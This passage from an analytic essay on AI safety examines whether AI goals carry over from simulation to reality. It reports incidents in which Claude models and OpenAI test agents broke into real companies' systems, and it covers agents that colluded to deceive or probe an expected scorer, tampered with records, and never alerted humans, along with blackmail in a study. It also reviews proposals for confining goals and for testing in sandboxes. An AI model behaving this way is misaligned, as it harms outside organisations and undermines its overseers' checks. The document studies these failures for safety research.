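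The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show that the belief caused the conduct. Something in a run might have made the model both more likely to call the scenario real and more likely to threaten someone. A model may also write that a scenario is real without being confident that it is. Since every run was fictional, the 55.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would threaten someone in a real company.

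Even taken at face value, the difference doesn't require two final goals. A model whose objective is to avoid replacement might hold back in a test because blackmail would count against it there. It would behave differently outside the test with the same objective, and testing would make it look better than it is.

### Claude models that took real companies for part of an exercise

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data.

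In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that the prompt had told Claude that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. When Claude's search led to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A run without a route to the internet could not have produced such an incident, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real company given the opportunity.

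Claude's mistake is the reverse of the usual worry about conditional objectives. Even a model somehow trained to attack only simulated companies would have attacked these three if its instructions said that everything within reach was simulated. Such a restriction protects real systems only to the extent that the model can recognise them as real.

The false belief does not fully explain the models' behavior. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once evidence emerged that the targets were real. Either the evidence varied between the runs, or the models responded to it differently. A difference in how they responded would be evidence about their dispositions, but six runs are too few to measure it.

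### OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI had disclosed the other, larger incident nine days earlier. The company was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

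The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

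Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer the company let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to end up on the board.

#### What they were aiming at

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit them, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of what the agents did next, including attacking a real company, was an attempt to understand or deceive the scorer they expected.

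METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
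| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because nearly all the agents had both aims, and METR notes that an agent might look for records of other attempts to learn how they were scored.

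METR's researchers could not read everything, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol produce these classifications and did not check them in detail. That model had taken part in the attack, and they suspect that it summarised the agents' conduct too charitably. Still, the general interest in the scorer is hard to doubt, because the scorer was also the main topic on the message board before the attack.

#### Whether they knew the target was out of bounds

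METR found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and one noted that the user "only authorizes target server". In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR had scanned for this question, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. This evidence contradicts an early article in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

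This knowledge seldom changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another left Hugging Face's machines running because it considered rebooting or deleting them unethical, but it kept using the access it had. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

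### Mistaken setting, pursuit of the score, or a goal that travels

A mistaken belief about the setting is a good explanation for how the Claude incidents began, but it doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face well. The OpenAI agents were mistaken about the scorer, but they knew that they were in a test and that the company outside it was real. A model can therefore believe both that it is in a test and that it is acting on something real.

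Pursuit of the score fits the OpenAI incident much better. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and the cases METR saw were aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. Pursuit of the score would also explain an apparent conflict with the blackmail study, in which a model behaved better when it said it was in a test, whereas the ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly. A system that tries to do whatever the test rewards would refrain from blackmail in a test of its ethics and look for a way past the scorer in a test of hacking. This link is speculative because the studies looked at different models.

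But many agents were not simply maximizing their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. A few of these believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Others described their actions as altruistic. One agent proposed such an experiment but withdrew when its own submission was due, because the risk of failing was too high. If the agents shared an objective, it was closer to "get these tasks passed" than to "maximize my reward".

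That wording brings the explanation close to Ngo's idea of a goal that applies wherever its description fits. The agents may have carried over from training a more general aim of getting work accepted by whatever is checking it. Their goal was not to do the tasks as the designers intended. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

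Training had also rewarded more specific habits. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the surrounding system, changed the time and earned its reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and mostly hoped to find something useful, as one would expect from a reinforced habit of seeking access.

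These examples weaken the incident as evidence about sandboxes in general. During some of the research model's training, agents had unintended access to the internet and an earlier message board, and going beyond the intended limits was sometimes rewarded. The model therefore had not learned everything in a closed environment and then spontaneously extended it to the outside world.

The incident does count against one assumption in the argument from the robot hand, that an objective about something inside the simulator would be harmless outside it. On the best-supported account, these agents' objective was to get a pass from the test's scorer. The scorer was software on a real computer, and some agents thought they might reach it through Hugging Face. Their objective could therefore be limited to the test even though they used means outside it.

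Ngo expected to give up on putting a cup on a table if that turned out to require world peace, but most of the agents on the message board carried on when passing seemed to require attacking another company. This supports a commenter's reply to Ngo that a goal's usual context gives less protection as agents get better at planning, at least for agents whose training has rewarded persistence.

However, the models' behavior changed with the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the sparse prompts used in research and then with the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. The model may have been following the product's instructions, which encourage it to stay within bounds.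 It may also have been responding to signs that it was in ordinary use. Adding only the instructions to the research set-up would help separate these explanations.

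## Proposals to keep an AI's goals inside a sandbox

Developers normally confine an AI by limiting what it can do. They cut its network connection, restrict its permissions or check its outputs. The incidents of July 2026 showed that such barriers can fail, and some researchers have proposed confining an AI's goals instead. If that worked, a system that escaped its sandbox would have no reason to do anything outside it.

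It isn't enough for the goal to leave out everything outside the sandbox. Write G for whatever the goal is about, and w for the state of the world outside. A system that plans ahead has a reason to influence w whenever the expected value

E[G | w]

differs between possible states w, according to the system's own model of the world. This happens if G includes something outside the sandbox. It also happens if G lies entirely inside but outside events can affect it, as when an agent expects to pass a test by breaking into another company's servers. A proposal to confine goals therefore has to make the outside world useless as a means as well as irrelevant as an end.

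### Training only in a narrow world

Training a system in a very small world might keep its goal from referring to anything outside that world. Games are the usual model. In *Logical game*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes real-world chess from logical chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe the opponent, drug them or rearrange the board while they look away. In logical chess, the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics, so a program trained only on logical chess never encounters anything it could bribe.

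*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum essay, argues that chess programs do not want to win. It responds to "The Problem", a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that uses chess programs to illustrate the relentless pursuit of an end. The essay points out that a finished chess program receives no reward for winning, doesn't look for more games and doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move. Many utility functions (rules that assign a value to each outcome) look like "trying to win" if we consider only legal chess moves, but few would still look like it in the real world. The author sees no way for training to select one of those few, because any part of the network that dealt with the real world would be useless for chess.

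A MIRI staff member who had worked on "The Problem" replied that chess systems are safe because they have few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. Someone could list all the moves in advance and confirm that none would kill anybody, which is impossible for a general system because it has far too many possible outputs. If the reply is right, the safety record of chess programs is no evidence that narrow training confines goals, since their limited outputs would make them harmless whatever their goals were.

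The essay's author answered that the outcome depends on how narrow the training is. On this view, a language model can produce any text, but training it to play chess would not make it want to win, because the training does not reward that desire. This is less certain now that language models trained to behave well or badly on one subject have been found to do the same on others.

Another commenter suggested that a difference in what systems have learned may explain both sides' intuitions. The Go program AlphaGo models only the board and the moves an opponent might make, whereas a language model has learned from text about almost everything. Narrow training probably does confine the goals of a system that has no concepts for anything outside its game. But if a system already has such concepts when it starts training on the game, its goal in the game can draw on everything it learned before.

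The point about utility functions is also less reassuring than it looks. If many utility functions fit the legal moves, we can't predict what the program would pursue with wider abilities. It might still pursue something competently, as the CoinRun agent did when researchers moved the coin.

Transfer results provide only limited evidence about this proposal. If engineers connected a chess program to a camera and a robot arm, it would play on a wooden board, and nobody would expect it to start bribing people. Its play would have transferred without its goal widening. The robot hand's case is much the same, so its success doesn't show that narrow training fails to confine goals.

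### Why usefulness works against confinement

A narrowly trained system is often of little use outside its training world, and the usual remedy, varying the simulator, weakens the confinement. This variation made both the cube-turning hand and the vision-language-action model far more successful on hardware because it removed the policy's dependence on particular features of the simulator. The method does not distinguish a skill's dependence on such features from a goal's, so if a policy's goal were tied to one simulator's friction or lighting, the variation would tend to break that tie too.

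Keeping an AI's goal inside a sandbox would require the goal to apply only there, even though the AI's skills work everywhere. If training varies the simulation enough, only the fact of being in a simulator could still tie the goal to the sandbox. Training in simulation doesn't reward that tie, so developers would be relying on luck for it to form.

One way around this trade-off is to take the results out of the sandbox and leave the system inside. A program that plays logical chess is useful to someone who copies its moves, and a theorem prover is useful to a mathematician who reads its proofs. Neither has to operate in the world. The sandbox must then represent a problem well enough for the solutions to hold in reality.

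### Preferences over a formal model

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, takes this route. He imagines an extremely detailed model of a sealed room, which contains a person with advanced cancer, a month's supplies, surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. The AI can send commands to the modelled equipment. Its preferences concern only what happens in this abstract room, for which there is no "rest of the universe". The procedure would be roughly as follows:

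1. The designers define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can.
2. The AI looks for commands that produce this outcome in the model, and reports how it did so.
3. Its early solutions probably exploit a gap in the definition and kill the modelled person. The designers tighten the definition, perhaps add tools, and run the model again.
4. When the solutions look sensible, people study them and adapt them for real patients.

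We can write the AI's task as

a\* = argmax_a U(f(s₀, a))

where s₀ is the starting state of the room, a is a list of commands, f calculates what the commands do in the room, and U scores the result. No term in the formula stands for the outside world.

One commenter objected that the outside world would still matter to the AI. People keep giving the AI's subjects cancer, so the surest cure might be to take over the real world and stop them. The commenter compared this to an AI that wants only to win an online shooting game, which could look up its opponents' real identities and use the game's chat to unsettle them. On this view, a goal about a model extends to whatever can influence the model.

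Another commenter replied that the designers would give the AI a fixed model, and it would search for good plans within that model, as a route-finding program searches a map. Unlike the game player, it would not infer a picture of the world from data. The simulated room would be "just a really really big formal math problem".

I think both commenters are right, but about different goals. Armstrong's proposal needs a goal about a mathematical result, and nothing that happens to any computer can change what f(s₀, a) is. The factors of 91, for example, are 7 and 13 even if someone smashes the machine computing them. The other kind of goal is about the computer that runs the room. Its memory is physical, so a system that wanted a certain entry there would have reasons to protect the machine or tamper with it. On the state-entry reading, the robot hand's objective would be of this second kind.

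A commenter pointed out that an AI which learns would form its own models of the room, and that someone would then have to prove that none of them ever represented anything beyond the room. A planner with a fixed model avoids this problem because it cannot learn, but it can use only what the designers put into the room. Armstrong accepts that the room would need a nearly perfect model of a human being, which means at least a whole-brain emulation, and he calls the use of cruder models unsolved. Other commenters were disturbed that such an emulation might be conscious and suffer. Armstrong replied that he had not yet considered that.

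Robot trials provide little evidence about this proposal, because they concern objectives that a policy acquires in training. Here the designers write the goal into the program, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. The puzzle software in the Rubik's Cube project was a planner of this kind, and its objective had no bearing on the plastic cube until engineers passed its output to the hand. The trials would become relevant if the room were too complicated for an ordinary search and developers trained a network to do the planning, because the network's objective might differ from U.

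### An episode in a sealed room

A goal can also concern the real world, but only up to a certain time. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes such an agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

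The agent chooses its actions to maximize

V = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m

where m is the number of steps in the current episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent can earn 0.6 at each, for a total of 60. A plan to gain power outside requires the operator to leave. If he leaves after step 20, the agent gets 12 and nothing more, however well the plan goes. An agent that added up rewards over its whole existence would see things differently. It would give up those 48 points to raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 in each of a million later steps, a gain of 400,000.

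Besides restricting the agent's actions, the walls therefore ensure that nothing it causes outside can affect the current episode's reward in time, so E[G | w] is the same whatever it might bring about there. But the agent also has to believe this, and it has to learn its model of the world from experience. Cohen and colleagues note that two models would fit its history equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator gives. In the other, its reward is the number stored in the computer, which someone could alter after the episode. An agent that adopted the second model might trick the operator into starting a process that later tampers with the memory.

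To steer the agent away from such models, they give it a prior that penalizes memory use. Apart from a factor for the size of the program, the starting probability of a model is proportional to

β^(space)

where β is between 0 and 1 and "space" is the memory the model needs during an episode. With β at one half, a model that needs ten extra units of memory starts out about 1,000 times less likely. With β at one tenth, it starts out ten billion times less likely. Memory is free between episodes, but a model has to output an episode's rewards before that episode ends. A model in which those rewards depend on later tampering must therefore work out events in the outside world while memory is scarce. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens avoids this expense.

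They call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their theorem states that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It relies on two main assumptions:

- The true description of the world, and of a human mentor who guides the agent's exploration, is among the possibilities the agent considers.
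- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build in practice, since it has to simulate the whole world many times. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the second assumption from ten standard test environments. The smallest networks that did well were generally wider in environments with more variables, though two environments with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. The evidence compares different environments, not one environment with and without its surroundings, and they don't claim that it settles the matter. The theorem also covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. For its earlier behaviour, they argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

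The design trades away some usefulness. The operator has to reward a proposed cancer treatment before anyone has tried it, so the agent has an incentive to make the proposal convincing, and correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument that the proposal will fail. The agent might also threaten the operator with harm outside the sandbox, but they think such a threat is unlikely to be credible, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

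BoMAI's goal is about a real person's keystrokes, so the proposal does not depend on confining a goal to a simulation, and evidence that goals carry over from simulation to reality would not count against it. Its weakness is that the goal must be limited to one episode. BoMAI has that limit by definition, but a network trained in separate episodes might not learn it. If nothing in one episode affects the next, "maximize reward in this episode" and "maximize reward for as long as possible" lead to the same behaviour in training. Drexler's hope for bounded services has the same problem.

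### Indifference to whatever is marked real

Developers could instead try to train a system not to care about reality. They might build a simulated office that contains a simulated computer running a game, label everything in the office "real", and reward the system only for what happens in the game. They would hope that, after enough varied examples, the system learns not to care about real things in general.

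Nothing in the office is real, so several rules fit the training equally well. The system might learn to ignore real things, things with the label, things that look like office furniture, or anything beyond the edge of the game's screen. Results from CoinRun suggest that the system may learn whichever rule is easiest, and a label is very easy to detect. A system that had learned to ignore labelled things might treat a power station as part of the game, because a power station does not carry the label.

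Removing the label from some training episodes would show whether the system depends on it, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Without the label, the system would have to rely on another cue, but the developers would have constructed that cue too. To do better, they would need real examples, such as a robot on a laboratory bench or a server they own.

Cotraining results are somewhat encouraging for these proposals, because cotrained networks learned to distinguish simulated from real images without a label. But when Wei and colleagues set a different destination for each of two environments, success fell as the destinations moved further apart. What the network learned about one destination may have interfered with what it learned about the other, so training different goals for simulation and reality could be possible but unreliable.

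Even a system that had learned the intended rule might still interfere with the real world. A system that is indifferent to what happens to a server would take it over if doing so raised its score in the game. Developers could penalize any interference with real things, but the system would then need to recognise which things are real, and the Claude incidents showed how that can fail.

### Testing goals in simulated worlds

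If goals carry over from simulation to the real world, developers might be able to check in simulation that a system has good ones. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes raising AI agents in simulated societies, which he calls simboxes, and selecting the designs that produce altruistic agents. The sandbox confines the agents during the test, but the plan works only if they remain altruistic outside it.

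A simbox would typically be a low-technology fantasy world with magic in place of advanced machinery. Its agents grow up, cooperate and compete until one gains decisive power. That agent might then have to choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and ruling permanently to their detriment. Human judges score its conduct and can inspect its thoughts. They might also copy the other agents out of the simulation and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

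The agents must not know that anyone is judging them. If they believed that a reward after death depended on their conduct, they would have a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges could not tell this from altruism. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose inhabitants lack the concepts of computation and simulation, and whose religions don't promise judgement for selfishness. He admits that human societies have repeatedly developed beliefs in divine judgement, but he takes some hope from Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

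Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, supports such tests as an extra layer of protection but argues that hiding the concept of computation from the agents, which helps to keep them in, also makes their world less like ours. The same training procedure might therefore produce altruistic agents in the simbox and selfish ones in reality. Byrnes thinks the tests are most useful when developers already have a detailed theory of why their method should work, because they can then design worlds that test where the method is likely to fail.

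Cannell replied that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 differ little in how altruistic they are, despite everything humanity learned in between. Any useful method should be at least that robust. The point is reasonable for people, who share a biology that evolved before either date. Whether it applies to an artificial mind depends on whether the designers have copied whatever makes human altruism stable, which the tests are supposed to establish.

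Armstrong had already warned against testing an AI in a virtual world, seeing that it "behaves", and then letting it affect the real one. He thought the two worlds were too different to predict an AI's behavior in one from its behavior in the other, though virtual worlds could still reveal ways AIs go wrong. Making them more realistic would not simply solve the problem, because a dangerous strategy that an AI invents in a realistic world is more likely to work in ours.

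Robotics gives the proposal some support, since behaviour learned in simulation sometimes carries over to real robots. But the robot teams learned how far to trust their simulators by comparing simulated results with results on hardware. Kadian and colleagues, for example, could improve their simulator's predictions only because they had already run their agents on a real robot. A team testing for altruism would want an accurate prediction before releasing a powerful agent for the first time. It could compare weaker agents in both settings, but the results might not hold for stronger ones.

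The proposal also suits a kind of system that developers are not currently building. Cannell insists that untested agents not learn from the internet. Today's language models learn from internet text before anyone tests them, and that text includes discussions of simulations and AI safety tests.

### Keeping the system unsure whether it is in a simulation

Another proposal relies on the AI always suspecting that it is in a simulation, whereas Cannell's requires that agents never suspect this. Developers would train the AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. By the time it reached the real world, it would have learned that apparent releases can be tests. It might then pass up a chance to seize power in case its makers were still watching.

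This leaves the AI's goal as it is and tries to make acting on it too risky. Suppose the AI thinks it is in a test with probability p. Seizing power would gain it an amount B if the world is real and cost it C if this is a test. It holds back only if

pC > (1 − p)B

or equivalently p > B/(B + C). If the gain and the cost are equal, it has to think a test more likely than not. If control of the real world is worth 100 times as much to it as avoiding a penalty in a test, it has to be more than 99% sure that it is in one. The proposal therefore needs far more than a lingering doubt when the possible gain is large. It also needs an AI that cares about the penalty.

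Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, argue that a highly capable AI would not remain in doubt. They give several ways in which it could recognise reality:

- The real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI itself came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run.
- People respond to what the AI does in ways that are hard to fake. If it made an exceptionally clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, each a reaction to the new situation.
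- The laws of physics form a simple, self-contained system, whereas a simulated environment looks more like a video game with an AI added to it.

Developers could try to interfere with the AI's reasoning whenever it made such checks. But they would have to understand its mind extremely well and keep up as it found new ways to check. If they understood it that well, they might do better to give it goals that required no deception.

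Some doubt might remain, since even our own universe could be a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doubt has little to do with the developers' nested simulations. The AI would have no reason to think that whoever simulated the universe wanted it to spare people. It could just as well imagine simulators who wanted the opposite, while the resources that people control would definitely be useful to it.

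These objections are strongest against a superintelligent system with wide access to the world. Current models are less certain of their surroundings, as Needham and colleagues found, so developers can probably keep them somewhat unsure for now.

However, a model that suspects it is in a simulation may not become cautious. The proposal assumes that it will behave as if someone will punish it for misconduct, but the Claude models that believed they were in a simulation and the OpenAI agents that knew they were in a test both attacked real companies. A system's behavior when it suspects a test depends on what it has learned that tests reward.

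### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it needs to be true | How the evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Train only in a narrow world | A system's goals and plans cannot include anything it has not met in training | Plausible for a chess program, but doubtful for a system that already has concepts of the wider world. The variation that makes a system useful outside also weakens its ties to the sandbox. |
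| Define preferences over a formal model | The system plans within a fixed model and cares about the mathematical result, not the computer | Robot trials say little, because the designers write the goal by hand. They become relevant if a trained network does the planning. |
| Limit the goal to an episode in a sealed room | Outside events cannot affect the reward in time, the system believes this, and it values only the current episode | Transfer from simulation is no threat, because the goal is already about the real world. A trained network might not learn to stop caring at the end of an episode. |
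| Train indifference to whatever is marked real | The system learns to recognise reality itself, not the marker | Experiments with coinciding features count against this. Real examples would help, but an indifferent system could still use real things as means. |
| Test for altruism in simulated worlds | Conduct in the simulation predicts conduct in reality | Behaviour can carry over, but robot teams needed real trials to learn how far to trust their simulators. |
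| Keep the system unsure whether it is in a simulation | The system cannot tell, cares about the penalty, and becomes cautious when in doubt | Current models can only partly recognise tests, but some behaved badly when they believed they were in a simulation or a test. |
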